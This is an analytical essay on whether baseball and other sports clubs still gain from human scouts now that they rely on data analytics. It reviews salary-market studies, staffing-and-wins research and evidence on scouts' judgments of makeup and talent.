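No club could detect an effect that small in its results. One good trade in half a century would justify a pro scout's job, but a club couldn't tell that trade from a lucky one. So general managers who fire their pro scouts or hire ten more haven't necessarily learned whether scouts add anything. They are acting mainly on what they believe and what the owner will let them spend.

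Scouts also do work other than forecasting. International scouts find teenagers and persuade them to sign, which even a perfect projection model could not do. Area scouts collect medical and personal information for others to judge. A club could keep all its scouts for this work even if it ignored their grades.

The number of scouts a club employs doesn't show how much it relies on them. A club with five scouts may give their opinions more weight than a club with 80, which may draft in its model's order. A media guide also lacks the numbers needed to work out how much weight a scout's opinion deserves. Houston could have learned much more from its own files by comparing how accurately it forecast minor leaguers before and after it stopped sending pro scouts to watch them.

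## Did clubs that changed the mix win more?

Clubs employ scouts and analysts to win games, and an accurate forecast is only one step towards that. The club also has to get the player at a sensible price, fit him into a team and help him improve. The tests of prediction left out these later steps. Results on the field reflect every step, so they are worth examining, but it is hard to tell which step produced them.

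*Shooting for Fit* (2026) illustrates the problem with relying on predictions alone. It used a model to choose rosters for all 30 National Basketball Association (NBA) teams in each summer from 2016 to 2023, with only the information their front offices had at the time and under the same salary rules. In almost all of the 240 cases, the model found a roster with a higher predicted offensive value than the real one. But the predictions came from the same model, and none of its rosters ever played a game. A program that searches a huge number of rosters for the highest prediction tends to pick one that the model overrates.

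### The price of getting on base

In *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, Hakes and Sauer (2006) tested *Moneyball*'s central economic claim, that clubs paid too little for hitters who got on base. Using performance and pay data from 1999 to 2004, they estimated how much a team's on-base percentage (how often its hitters reach base) and slugging percentage (bases gained from hits per official at-bat) contributed to winning. A second regression estimated how much each added to a hitter's salary the following year. A skill is a bargain if it contributes more to wins than its effect on salaries would suggest.

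Clubs underpaid for on-base percentage from 2000 to 2003 but stopped doing so in 2004, the season after *Moneyball* came out. *A New Test of the Moneyball Hypothesis* called the speed of this change surprising and questioned the method used to measure it.

Hakes and Sauer's follow-up paper, *The Moneyball Anomaly and Payroll Efficiency*, extended the data to 1986–2006 and separated a hitter's patience, meaning how often he walks or gets hit by a pitch, from his other skills. Pay for patience hit a low in 2001, rose in 2002 and 2003, and jumped in 2004. It then fell back to its 2003 level by 2006.

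The rise therefore began before the book, which is the main problem with crediting the book for it. *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market* (Baumer and Zimbalist, 2014) used a longer period and better information on which players were free to negotiate their pay. The table gives its estimate of the percentage rise in a hitter's salary for a 1% rise in his patience.

| Period | Rise in salary |
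|---|---|
| 1985–1997 | 0.138% |
| 1998–2002 | 0.146% |
| 2003–2007 | 0.239% |
| 2008–2012 | 0.211% |

Baumer and Zimbalist concluded that the market had corrected itself by 2006, and that the jump in 2004 was a blip in a change that took decades. They also thought clubs had overpaid for patience at the plate for a few years after *Moneyball*, so a club that copied Oakland late may have done worse than one that ignored the book.

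In *Moneyball Revisited*, Yashiki and Nakazono (2021) reproduced the original result with data from 1989 to 2018 but argued that it was backwards. They said a point of on-base percentage is not comparable to a point of slugging because the two statistics have different spreads. On a common scale, slugging contributed more to winning than on-base percentage did. Slugging also had the larger effect on pay before *Moneyball* was published, but afterwards the two statistics affected pay about equally, so they concluded that clubs had started to underpay sluggers.

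Changing the scale alone can't turn a bargain into a bad buy, because if the unit of slugging doubles, its effect on wins and its price both double, and a club gets the same number of wins per dollar. But Yashiki and Nakazono scaled wins by the spread between teams and pay by the spread between players, so comparing the two is risky. They agree with Hakes and Sauer that clubs began to pay relatively more for getting on base.

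Holmes, Simmons and Berri, in *Moneyball and the Baseball Players' Labor Market*, disputed even that. Among free agents signing new contracts, they found no closer link between salary and on-base percentage after 2003. Newly negotiated salaries are the cleanest measure of the market price, but this sample leaves out most players. On-base percentage was probably underpriced, though estimates of how much and until when depend on which players' salaries are counted.

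Anyone could calculate a hitter's on-base percentage in 2002. Oakland's advantage here came from knowing how much a walk was worth, and a club could learn that without firing any scouts.

### Analytics and wins

Ramy Elitzur, an accounting professor at the University of Toronto, combined data from 1985 to 2013 on clubs' payrolls, playoff success, players' contributions and the spread of analytics. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Why the 'Moneyball advantage' is not always a home run*, he counted only two clubs that used analytics to choose players between 1997 and 2001. Three more were doing so by 2002, and more than three quarters of the league by 2013. The advantage from using analytics was strongest up to 2003 and had gone by 2008.

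Elitzur's earlier working paper, *Moneyball And Major League Teams Pay-Performance* (2016), found that very few clubs did significantly better than their payrolls would predict, and that a reputation for playing "Moneyball" had very little to do with results. Until *Moneyball* came out, Billy Beane did significantly better than general managers who didn't use analytics, but he then lost that lead. Some executives with similar views hired after 2002, including Andrew Friedman and Theo Epstein, did significantly better than all the other general managers. So the advantage may have passed from clubs that used analytics at all to clubs that used it well. Arthur (2020) likewise argued in *Moonshot* that hiring more analysts still brought substantial rewards.

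This evidence is limited because there were only five such clubs before the book, and people noticed them partly because they were winning, as Lewis did with Oakland. A club that attracts attention at its peak will usually decline afterwards, even if its methods work as well as ever.

The most careful estimate comes from basketball. Wang, Sarker and Hosoi (2025), in *The Effect of Basketball Analytics Investment*, collected analytics staff numbers for each NBA club over 12 seasons, or 360 team-seasons. The league had 11 analytics staff in 2009 and 132 in October 2022. The researchers used two-way fixed effects, which in effect compares each club with itself in other seasons after removing whatever changed for the whole league each year. This rules out permanent differences between clubs, such as the size of their home market, as an explanation. They also adjusted for payroll, injuries, scheduling,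 the experience of players and coaches, and how much of the roster had stayed together.

Each additional analyst was associated with 1.25 more wins in an 82-game season, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.3. The estimate from a simpler regression without the fixed effects was 0.5 wins, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers found no significant effect on how far clubs went in the playoffs.

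Clubs rarely hire analysts and change nothing else. A new owner might bring in analysts, a better general manager and better doctors in the same year, and the method would attribute to the analysts any improvement that came from changes it had not measured. NBAStuffer, the website that supplied the analyst counts, includes executives known for favouring data, such as Daryl Morey, so hiring a good general manager can count as adding an analyst. Wang and colleagues checked for hidden causes by showing that their model's errors were uncorrelated with its fitted values. But fitting a regression by least squares makes that correlation zero in any data set, so the check could not detect hidden causes.

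The estimate also looks too high. In the same model, an extra win cost about $9.3 million in player salaries, which would make one analyst worth nearly $12 million a year, probably dozens of times what an analyst earns. Clubs were expanding their analyst staffs quickly, by about 29% a year, but a club that believed an analyst was worth that much would have hired far more.

According to Wang and colleagues, earlier studies found less evidence that analytics helped clubs win. Freeman (2016) compared clubs in four American leagues in a single season and found no advantage for those that had adopted analytics. Chu and Wang (2019) counted research staff at baseball clubs from 2014 to 2017. After they adjusted for payroll, larger staffs were associated with more wins only in 2015.

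None of these studies measured the mix of scouts and analysts. If clubs hired both at the same time, the analysts may be getting credit for the scouts' work. *New Front Office Data Shows Teams Are Keeping Scouts* (Arthur, 2025) covers baseball clubs' staffing, but no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to estimate how scouting staff or budgets affect wins.

### Houston's results

Without such a study, people cite famous clubs as evidence. Merrimack College's *Two in A Row* (2018) declared that the debate about analytics had ended, or should have, the night Houston won the 2017 World Series.

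Houston built that team before it made most of its scouting cuts, and three of its best players, José Altuve, George Springer and Dallas Keuchel, were in the organization before Jeff Luhnow arrived. The title therefore can't show how a club does without scouts or how much Houston's scouts contributed. One of them told The Ringer that even before the mass layoffs, anything subjective "took a huge back seat to the numbers".

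The club kept winning after the cuts. It reached the American League championship series every year from 2017 to 2023 and won a second World Series in 2022. Then it declined. *GM Dana Brown, Astros mutually agree to part ways* (2026) reported a record of 65 wins and 66 losses when the general manager left in August 2026, although the club was only half a game out of first place.

The timing of Houston's success and decline doesn't show whether cutting scouts hurt the club. People who think clubs can do without most scouts point to the years of winning. Those who disagree can answer that players take years to reach the majors, so the 2022 champions still relied on players found before the cuts, and the damage appeared later. But the decline also came after Houston had begun to rebuild its scouting under a general manager who was a former scout.

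Other things changed at the same time. Houston stole opponents' signs during its first championship season, which may have helped it win. As punishment, the league took away its first- and second-round draft picks in 2020 and 2021, which would have produced some of the young players it lacked in 2026. Houston also lost Alex Bregman to free agency and traded Kyle Tucker.

Houston was also unusually good at improving players it already had or had just acquired. Ryan Pressly had been an almost exactly average relief pitcher for five seasons when the club traded for him in July 2018, without relying on a scout's visit. Its analysts told him to throw his curveball more and to drop a pitch that left-handed hitters found easy. For the rest of the season he allowed 0.77 earned runs per nine innings, when the average for relievers was close to four. Some of that was surely luck, since it covered only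 two months. But a scout who had graded Pressly as average in June would have been right about the pitcher he saw, and Houston still gained by acquiring him. A club's wins therefore depend on how well it improves players as well as how well it judges them.

### The Dodgers and the Rays

Baseball America counted 71 scouts each at the Los Angeles Dodgers, the Tampa Bay Rays and the Kansas City Royals in 2021, even after the pandemic cuts, but the three clubs had very different results. The Dodgers won the World Series in 2020, 2024 and 2025, and the Rays lost it in 2020. The Royals lost 106 games in 2023. People who favour combining scouts with analytics prefer to cite the Dodgers and the Rays, which are both strong in analytics.

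The two clubs are not independent examples, because Andrew Friedman ran the Rays until 2014 and then moved to the Dodgers. He was one of the executives who stood out in Elitzur's working paper, and his management skill could explain much of both records.

The Dodgers also have far more money than most clubs, so they can afford 71 scouts whether or not the scouts help. Their payroll in 2021 was almost $250 million, nearly twice the league average. PECOTA projected 103 wins for them in the 2025 season even before they signed the reliever Tanner Scott (The Ringer, 2025).

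The Rays are a better example because they win with a low payroll. Elitzur pointed out on Rotman Insights Hub that the winners of the five World Series from 2016 to 2020 were all in the top third of payrolls in 2021, while the Rays were one of only two finalists outside it. Using 2021 payrolls exaggerates the link between spending and winning, because successful teams become more expensive. But Baumer and Zimbalist found that payroll accounted for only about 23% of the variation in clubs' winning percentages from 1986 to 2006.

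Luck would obscure the answer even if clubs were otherwise identical. A team with an even chance of winning each of its 162 games would average 81 wins, with a standard deviation of about six from chance alone. If a good scouting department is worth two wins a season, a club that abolished it would need about 80 seasons before the change and 80 after for the two-win difference to reach twice its standard error.

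### Why shared data stop being an advantage

Sig Mejdal saw an advantage disappear when he moved from St. Louis to Houston. His projections of college players had helped the Cardinals draft more future major leaguers over several seasons than any other club, many of them in late rounds. He expected the same in Houston, but players the Astros hoped to get in the fifth round went in the second or third. Mejdal told The Ringer that methods only a few clubs had used between 2005 and 2010 were now "table stakes".

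His projections were at least as accurate as before, but rival clubs had begun to value the same players, which raised their price. The NBA estimate has the same limit, because if every club hires another analyst, the average club still wins 41 of its 82 games. Baseball's owners have since gone further and agreed to share their minor-league data, according to a Baseball Prospectus headline from December 2025.

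In these conditions, a scout can become more valuable to a club without becoming more accurate. Suppose for simplicity that rivals' estimate of a player sets his price, and that a club buys whenever its own better-informed estimate is higher. The club gains more when its information moves its estimates further from its rivals'. If the differences follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of σ wins, the club gains an average of about 0.4σ wins per player it considers.

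Suppose the club's model shifts its estimates by a standard deviation of one win, and its scouts' private information independently shifts them by a standard deviation of 0.3 wins. Together they shift the estimates by a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1.04 wins. Once every club has the model, the club's only remaining advantage is the 0.3-win standard deviation from its scouts' information.

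| Average gain per player considered, in wins | Without scouts | With scouts | Scouts' contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this club has the model | 0.399 | 0.417 | 0.018 |
| Every club has the model | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

The scouts know exactly as much in both rows, but their contribution is nearly seven times as large in the second. When the club had the model to itself, the model usually settled whether a player was a bargain, and the scouts rarely changed the answer. Once everybody has the model, only the scouts can tell the club something that the price doesn't already include. (The club as a whole is still worse off, because it has lost the advantage the model gave it.)

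The example depends heavily on the scouts' information being private. Scouts from rival clubs watch the same games, and anything they all notice raises a player's price, just as shared data do. New measurements may also capture some of what scouts used to see, which would shrink the 0.3. Private information can also come from sources other than scouts. For a time, Houston taped over the brand name on its high-speed cameras so that rivals wouldn't learn what it was using. No public study has tested whether scouts have become more valuable in this way.

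### What a scout must add to repay the cost

An amateur scout can repay his or her salary by finding one good player, because clubs pay young players much less than they are worth. Baumer and Zimbalist explained that the club alone sets a player's salary in his first years, usually close to the league minimum, which was $490,000 in 2013. He can then go to arbitration, and later he can sign with any club. A Boston University study that Business Wire described in 2026 found that bidding for free agents can make a club's spending less efficient, while stars cost less among players not yet eligible for arbitration.

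The figures below are assumptions, chosen to be round and roughly plausible.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Scout's salary and benefits | $90,000 a year |
| Scout's travel | $60,000 a year |
| Price of one win on the open market | $8 million |
| An average regular's value before free agency | 12 wins over six seasons |
| His total pay in those seasons | $26 million |
| Average wait between the draft and those wins | 7 years |
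| Discount for waiting | 8% a year |

The 12 wins would cost $96 million on the open market, so a club that drafts such a player gains $70 million, or about $41 million after the discount for waiting. A scout who costs $150,000 a year would therefore break even by finding, about once every 270 years, a regular whom the club would otherwise have missed. A department of 20 such scouts would need to find one every 14 years.

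Expressing this as a chance is more realistic. Only 13.6% of the players who entered the minors from 2006 to 2008 reached the majors, The Ringer reported, and even fewer became regulars. Suppose the player a model prefers in some middle round has a 5% chance of becoming a regular. A scout who once a year persuades the club to take someone else in that round breaks even if the replacement has a 5.4% chance. Distinguishing a 5% chance from a 5.4% chance with any confidence would take about 29,000 picks of each kind, and the whole league makes only about 600 a year. Most scouts work on contracts of one or two years, according to Baseball America.

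But under these assumptions, a small error in deciding when to follow a scout costs the club more than it pays the scout. If the scout's preferred player has a 4.5% chance, taking the advice loses the club about $205,000 a year.

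## Which human skills kept their value?

Scouting involves different tasks, and human judgment has kept its value much more in some than in others. A club therefore needs to know which of a scout's judgments are worth following. Researchers have compared people's judgments with what players later did for a few of these tasks, but the only evidence for most of them is what scouts and their employers say.

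| Task | What happened to it | Evidence that people still add something |
|---|---|---|
| Judging pitch speed, spin and movement | Radar and cameras took it over | None |
| Reporting on coming opponents | Statistics and video took over most of it | No public test |
| Judging players with little data | Scouts still do it, with more data each year | Measured, in a few small tests |
| Choosing between players with similar numbers | Scouts still do it | Scouts' and executives' word |
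| Assessing makeup | Scouts still do it, and some clubs add questionnaires | Measured for questionnaires and coaches' ratings, but not for scouts |
| Gathering medical and family information | A league website now collects the medical part | Scouts' and executives' word |
| Seeing which flaws coaching can mend | Analysts and training centres now share it | Individual cases, many of them failures |
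| Winning a player's trust | Scouts still do it | Scouts' and executives' word |

### What instruments took over

Before radar guns, the best way to judge a fastball was to see whether batters swung and missed, according to Mike Toomey, a Kansas City Royals executive who began scouting in the 1980s. This worked poorly for a teenager who faced weak hitters. The first guns were not much better. Toomey told The Ringer that when he watched pitchers with Joe Branzell, an early user, Branzell's gun would read 83 miles an hour on a pitch that could have been 90. On the usual scouting scale, a difference of seven miles an hour separates an average fastball from an 80, the top grade.

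Tracking equipment removed that kind of error and added measurements, such as spin, that nobody can make by eye. By 2017, when FanGraphs published *Can Scouts and Statcast Coexist?*, the major leagues' tracking system could automate much of what scouts had done by eye or with stopwatches and radar guns.

Statistics and video replaced most advance scouts, and some clubs have since used software for the decisions those scouts' reports used to inform. Sam (2026), in *MLB Reportedly Outlaws Use of Dugout iPads to Access AI*, relayed an estimate that up to a third of clubs had used dugout tablets for advice on substitutions, pitch selection or other in-game choices. In July 2026 the league stopped clubs from using the tablets to access generative AI. People in the dugout still make those decisions because of a rule, so the fact that they do isn't evidence that they decide better than the software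 would.

Soccer clubs use similar tools between matches. In *TSG 1899 Hoffenheim*, Hardy (2026) described how the German club uses software from SAP, its shirt sponsor, to search match clips for patterns in opponents' play. The club's head of football intelligence said the software made the search quicker.

### A pitcher whom measurement found

After two seasons at the University of Missouri, Michael Plassmeyer did not look like a future professional. He had allowed about five earned runs per nine innings in each season. In the second, he allowed almost eight against conference opponents and lost his place as a starting pitcher. His fastball was unimpressive at close to 90 miles an hour. More promisingly, he walked few batters and struck out about one an inning.

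That summer he went to a training centre in St. Louis, where a pitch-tracking machine showed that his fastball had a high spin rate. Backspin makes a fastball drop less than hitters expect, so his was most effective high in the strike zone. He had been throwing it low, as pitchers traditionally did. He also began to throw a mile or two an hour faster, improved his breaking ball and used it much more often. The next season he struck out 103 batters, walked 17 and allowed about three earned runs per nine innings. Seattle drafted him in the fourth round in 2018 and paid him $425,000.

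By then Plassmeyer's ordinary statistics were good too, so a scout without tracking data might have noticed him. The Ringer wrote that he would almost certainly have gone later in the draft without the data, and a member of Seattle's front office confirmed that the readings were part of his appeal. Measurement had helped him improve and gave Seattle a reason to believe the improvement was real. By the end of 2023 he had pitched only a handful of games in the majors. His case is good evidence that data can change a club's opinion of a player, but weaker evidence that the scouts had badly misjudged him.

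Area scouts still had a role. Missouri's head coach gave them spin rates and other data to persuade them that a pitcher deserved a chance. The Ringer reported that some scouts were reluctant to ask their own front offices for such data for fear of seeming to follow the numbers blindly.

### Players with little data

The best evidence for human judgment concerns players with short records. Coaches' ratings of Swiss 13-year-olds improved a forecast that already used tests and questionnaires, and Baseball America's rankings improved a projection of minor leaguers. Neither study involved club scouts watching high school or international players, so they support that work only indirectly. For players with no record at all, though, there is no statistical model to use instead of a scout.

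Fewer players are in that position now. *High School Statcast Visuals Are Here* (Doyle, 2026) introduced public data on high school hitters for the 2027 draft, including bat speed, sprint speed and how often they chase pitches outside the strike zone. By the end of the summer, most of these hitters have at least 60 times at bat in the data, and the busiest have close to 150. That is a very small sample for some purposes. A hitter with a long-run strikeout rate of 20% could easily strike out anywhere from 10% to 30% of the time over 60 times at bat. The small sample matters less for bat speed, because a sensor measures it directly on every swing.

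Doyle leaves out ordinary high school games so that everyone in the data has faced strong pitching. As a result, players who can't get to tournaments and showcases are missing from the data. The Conversation linked clubs' growing use of data to the rise of expensive travel teams. Lou Collier, a retired Black player, said that scouts used to find children like him, but that such a child would never get an opportunity today. Black players' share of opening-day rosters fell from 18% in 1991 to 6.2% in 2023, although the fall began well before most clubs relied on data. Scouts may keep their advantage longest with players who can't pay for the events where clubs collect measurements.

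Clubs can also collect more measurements without knowing what they predict. *Psychomotor and visual skills underlying position specialization* analysed tests of 1,352 elite youth players from a USA Baseball development programme. The tests measured grip strength, vision, explosiveness and decision speed, and the results were related to the positions the players played. A club choosing among the players would need to know how the results relate to careers.

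### Players whose numbers look alike

Keith Law thought that, once clubs have plenty of data, scouts help mostly "on the margins", by choosing between players with similar statistics and tracking data. The scout picks the player who resembles a type they have seen over 15 or 20 years, and may not be able to explain the choice.

Scouts could add value by judging which of two players with the same projection will do better, because such players can have very different careers. A club could easily test this by recording which player the scout preferred in each pair with nearly equal projections and later checking who did better. It would take about 400 pairs to distinguish a scout who is right 55% of the time from one who is guessing. No club has published such a test, and the nearest public result is discouraging. NFL clubs, which had both scouts and data, did barely better than chance when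 they ranked neighbouring draft prospects at the same position.

In *Exploring the ‘Intangible Player Characteristics’ that Junior Hockey Scouts Consider*, scouts said they used personal qualities to choose between players with similar physical, technical and tactical ability. Their accounts don't show whether they chose well.

Researchers have also tried to separate similar players with psychological tests. *Identification of 'sleeping' talent in elite ice hockey using psychological characteristics* covered 95 Canadian players aged 15 and 16, of whom 25 were picked in the first two rounds of a junior draft. Among the other 70, the researchers looked for "sleepers", players who do better than their late draft position suggests. According to SIRC, a Canadian sport research centre, tests of planning and eye movements classified almost 85% of the late picks correctly. But experienced scouts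 had decided who counted as a sleeper, so the result shows that the test results matched the scouts' judgments, not that either was right about the players' careers.

In a smaller study described by McGill University, 40 elite players took game-sense tests while five scouts followed them for a year. Fortin-Guichard, one of the researchers, said that scouts were still the best overall at identifying talent, and that tests could help them find players they had overlooked for being short or unusual.

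### Does makeup predict careers?

Makeup, or a player's character, is the quality scouts most often say data can't capture. Pat Gillick, who won three World Series as a general manager, told The Conversation that judging it means talking to a player's school counselor, coach, teammates and other students.

A column in Baseball Prospectus described makeup, the scouting term for a player's character, as a messy mix. The term covers the qualities of a good employee as well as those that affect how someone plays, so a makeup grade can be partly a forecast of performance and partly a preference about whom the club wants around.

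When another Baseball Prospectus writer asked scouts from six clubs for players who owed their position more to makeup than to physical ability, their answers included Evan Longoria, Buster Posey and Dustin Pedroia. These players were already stars, and it's easy to see good character in a star. Pedroia is also weak evidence for the value of judging makeup, because PECOTA, which had no data on his character, rated him much more highly than Baseball America's writers did. The scouts also named three prospects, who are a fairer test. Nick Franklin and Blake Swihart never lasted as major-league regulars, and Drew Vettleson never reached the majors.

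No public study appears to have compared scouts' makeup grades with careers. Psychologists have studied questionnaires and coaches' ratings, with mixed results.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a study of 104 minor leaguers, *Psychological skills as predictors of performance and survival in professional baseball* (Smith and Christensen, 1995). Players answered a questionnaire about skills such as coping with pressure, and coaches and managers rated them on the same skills. After an adjustment for physical skills, each measure explained about 20% of the variation in batting averages, as much as physical skills did. The psychological measures also predicted who would still be in professional baseball two and three years later. They correlated only weakly with physical skills, so they measured something different.

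However, coaches and managers have some say in who stays, which may have helped their ratings come true. The study also compared psychological skills with experts' ratings of physical skills, not with a projection from statistics. If a hitter copes well with pressure, his past statistics should already reflect it, so information about psychological skills may add much less to a projection model than to ratings of physical skills.

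One study that did adjust for past performance, *Personality as a Predictor of Hitting and Pitching Performances* (Palmateer, Petrie and Moore, 2023), found that personality did not significantly predict how 119 pitchers and 115 hitters performed in their first minor-league season. But the researchers suggested that a single season may be too short for good habits to improve performance.

Gee, Marshall and King (2010), in *Should coaches use personality assessments in the talent identification process?*, followed hockey players for much longer. They gave a personality test to 124 amateurs at an NHL club's evaluation camp before the 1991 draft. Players got one point for each of five traits they had, including competitiveness, self-confidence and willingness to accept coaching. Fifteen years later, the total score explained a little under 9% of the variation in NHL points (goals plus assists).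 The sample was so small that the true figure could be anything from almost nothing to about 28%.

That analysis covered only the 49 players who had appeared in at least 82 NHL games, so it can't show whether the score predicts who reaches the league, which is what a club most wants to know on draft day. Gee and colleagues also left out draft position, so they didn't test whether the score adds anything to scouts' opinions. Marshall, one of the three researchers, had created the test.

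*Psychological talent predictors in youth soccer* reviewed studies with results ranging from no significant effect among 159 Portuguese players to a large effect of motivation among 114 Finns. In a much larger German study of more than 1,700 boys, those whom academies later selected scored only 0.20 to 0.27 standard deviations better on measures such as hope for success and fear of failure. If a club compared a random selected boy with a random unselected boy, the selected boy would have the better score about 57% of the time.

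Character probably has a modest effect over several years, and questionnaires can detect some of it. It is unknown whether a scout who has spoken to the school counselor can detect more. Personal impressions may also carry prejudice. Rob Arthur, who worked on The Ringer's analysis of the Cincinnati reports, discussed on *Down on the Farm Podcast 11/10/26* (Lane, 2026) how scouts' descriptions of players can convey racial bias and whether anyone can reasonably measure makeup.

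Some of the junior hockey scouts said their teams would never draft certain players because of their character. A club could learn a good deal from the career records of any players it rejected this way who were taken by other teams.

### Flaws, families and trust

Clubs used to draft great athletes who played baseball badly, believing that coaches could teach them. Law said this doesn't usually work. In 1995 Philadelphia used the 14th pick on Reggie Taylor, an outfielder with superb physical tools, when it could have had the pitcher Roy Halladay, a future Hall of Famer. Cincinnati's scouts also loved Taylor. Such failures are a reason to doubt that scouts could tell which flaws would disappear, though a few famous cases don't show how often these picks failed.

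Data has since made some of these repairs more predictable. Analysts in Houston knew what Ryan Pressly should change before the club traded for him, and Plassmeyer's spin rate showed where he should aim. But better coaching makes players harder to forecast, because a pitcher can now change a lot in one winter. A forecast of his career has to include a guess about who will coach him and how well he will respond.

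Clubs also need scouts less for gathering medical facts. By 2019 the league required them to sign amateur players up to Draft Prospect Link, a website where players upload biographical, vision and medical documents for all 30 clubs. Shared documents give no club an advantage. A scout who visits a player's family can still learn things that other clubs don't know, but no public data show how often that improves a decision.

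Winning a player's trust matters most when he can choose his club, as international players can. An article in The Conversation describes four years spent filming Texas Rangers scouts as they built relationships with prospects and their families. It treats the club's 2023 World Series title as confirmation that the personal approach still works, but too many other things contribute to a title for it to confirm this. A better test would be how often players choose a club when a rival offers the same money.

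### From verdicts to inputs

An essay in Baseball Prospectus argued that scouting reports are data in an unfamiliar form, and that a good researcher never throws good data away. Many clubs now treat the reports this way, asking scouts for information and leaving the final judgment to a model or a group of executives.

Some ask for a range of probabilities as well as a single grade. Kiley McDaniel gave the example of two minor leaguers who both deserve a 40 for hitting. One is polished and has already done better than expected, but has no chance of becoming an average major leaguer. The other is raw, with a 10% chance of becoming an above-average one. Suppose each is worth nothing to a major-league club unless he improves, and an above-average player is worth three wins a season. The second player is then worth an average of 0.3 wins a season and the first zero, a difference that can't be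 seen from their identical grades.

Probabilities also make a scout's forecasts easier to check. If a scout gives 100 hitters a 10% chance, about ten should succeed. If only two or three do, the scout is probably too optimistic and the club can correct for it.

Analysts also choose questions for scouts that fill gaps in the model. Law wanted Toronto's scouts to grade plate discipline partly because the club had no reliable pitch data on amateurs. Some clubs now ask scouts to grade a pitcher's command of his fastball separately from his command of his other pitches. New data can make these questions less necessary. Doyle's figures on how often high school hitters chase bad pitches cover much of what Law needed a scout to judge.

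But Law thought the skill that would last was recognizing something about a player without being able to say what it is, and a form with many specific questions captures that poorly. An overall grade can capture it. A club that stops collecting overall grades can never find out whether its scouts had the skill, so it would do better to keep collecting the grades even if it gives them no weight.

### Which scouts adapted?

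Carl Moesche, who took the analytics course before joining Boston, said it had made him more open-minded and more willing to take a second look at a player. He now has to support what he saw with statistics in his reports. This probably helped him stay employed, but a scout who keeps revising his opinion until it fits the numbers has less to add to the model. A club could avoid this by having scouts record an initial grade before they see the data.

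Other clubs hired scouts who had learned the work by writing about baseball for the public. CBS Sports reported that Cleveland put two such writers in charge of scouting before the 2017 season. Victor Wang, who ran professional scouting, had published influential studies of draft pick value before finishing his first year at university. Clint Longenecker, who coordinated amateur scouting, had written for Baseball America.

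Clubs hired several writers who had worked under Jason Parks at Baseball Prospectus. Parks placed writers around the country to watch prospects in person and had them write in the format clubs use. Six of these writers got jobs as scouts or interns in one winter.

Wang said that a public portfolio shows a candidate's feel for scouting, work ethic and curiosity. It also contains forecasts with dates, which a club could check before hiring the writer, though nobody quoted in the article described doing so. Clubs can rarely check a scout's forecasts this way if the reports belong to a rival. Some people in the industry gave less flattering reasons for hiring writers, such as getting two young writers for the price of one experienced scout. Christopher Crawford, a prospect writer, thought writers were also easier to win over to advanced statistics than former players were.

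Frank Marcos, who ran the league's scouting bureau, said many older scouts were looking for work because they had been unable to adapt. Sports Illustrated (2019) found Wade Taylor, a scout for 20 years, delivering parcels, and Bob Johnson, a 72-year-old who had worked for six teams, offering to scout for expenses alone. But clubs were also saving money on experienced staff, so losing a job is not good evidence that a scout failed to adapt.

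Clubs were still recruiting both data staff and scouts in late 2026. In October the Tampa Bay Rays advertised on FanGraphs for an "Amateur Data Technician" (*Job Posting*, 2026), and in December the Boston Red Sox advertised there for an area scout in southern California.

### Cameras, tests and AI

In 2019 a front-office source told The Ringer that statistics show only a player's results, while a scout looks at how he gets them. A college hitter may succeed with a swing that won't work against major-league pitching. The source thought clubs might no longer need scouts once computer vision could measure all of this.

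Clubs have begun to measure how players move. In 2023 the company Uplift Labs used two iPhone cameras and AI to analyse prospects' movements at baseball's pre-draft combine. Fortune (2023) reported that the data might help forecast the players' potential and injuries. Donna Moxley Scarborough, a biomechanics expert for the Red Sox, has used 3D video to evaluate pitchers the club might acquire (INFORMS, 2025). It's too early to know how well such measurements predict careers, since many of the players at the 2023 combine have barely reached the majors.

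Researchers have also tested abilities that scouts might call instincts. Burris, Vittetoe and colleagues (2018), in *Sensorimotor abilities predict on-field performance in professional baseball*, gave 252 professional players eight tests of how they see and react. The scores helped predict how often players reached base, walked and struck out, after the researchers adjusted for age, position and league.

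The evidence for a commercial intelligence test is weaker. *The Athletic Intelligence Quotient and Performance Outcomes in Professional Baseball* (Bowman, Boone and colleagues, 2021) reports on 149 minor leaguers from one organization who took the test before the 2014 season. Their scores explained an extra 7.6% of the variation in hitting beyond age, country of origin and field position. Oddly, players who processed information more slowly hit better. For pitchers, the scores predicted earned runs but not the measure designed to isolate what a pitcher controls. The study did not adjust for past performance, and two of its four authors had created the test.

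None of this shows that a machine can replace a good scout's eye. But scouts once judged pitch speed, catchers' framing and plate discipline by eye, and instruments now measure all three, so it would be rash to assume that any visual skill will always require a human. Knowledge gained from conversation has kept its standing longer, though partly because few people have tested its value.

Soccer recruiters disagree about how far to trust the new tools. *'The data will always override'* (Rzouki, 2026) describes how the Saudi club Al Kholood looks for undervalued players with Teamworks Player ID, which assesses about 100,000 players in more than 200 leagues. If one scout could properly assess 200 players a year, a club would need 500 scouts to cover that many, so the system is useful even if it assesses each player less accurately than a scout would.

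In *How to scout a football player* (Curren and Davies, 2026), the head of recruitment at a European club gave the opposite view. He said that data are very good for defining what a club wants, but that a club from a smaller league gains most from deciding quickly, on gut feeling and without data. Deciding quickly can help even if the choices are no more accurate, because a small club may sign a player before a richer one has finished its analysis.

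## What happens when people can overrule the model?

A scout with information the model lacks can still make its forecasts worse. Suppose the model's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1.0 win a season, and the scout's private information should move the forecasts by a standard deviation of 0.4 wins. If the scout moved each forecast by exactly the right amount, the error would fall to 0.92. But people don't weigh the same facts the same way every time. If the scout's adjustments also contain random error of 0.6 wins, the final error rises to 1.10, and the club would have done better to ignore the scout's information, even though it was true and useful. An overconfident scout who moved every forecast two and a half times as far as the information justified would do just as badly, even with no random error.

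People can also overrule the model on the wrong players, such as those who remind them of a recent mistake. Clubs rarely publish the results of overruling a model, so most of the measurements come from employers, courts and laboratories. But football coaches publicly make one kind of decision thousands of times a season, and anyone can compare their choices with a model's advice.

### Fourth down

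In American football a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it can kick the ball away (a punt), kick for three points if it is close enough, or "go for it" and try to gain the remaining distance. If it goes for it and fails, the opponents take over where the play ended.

Going for it is the better choice when the chance of success is greater than

**(K − F) / (S − F)**

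where *S*, *F* and *K* are the team's chances of winning the game after a success, after a failure and after a kick. Suppose these are 58%, 44% and 49%. The team should then go for it if it will succeed more than 36% of the time.

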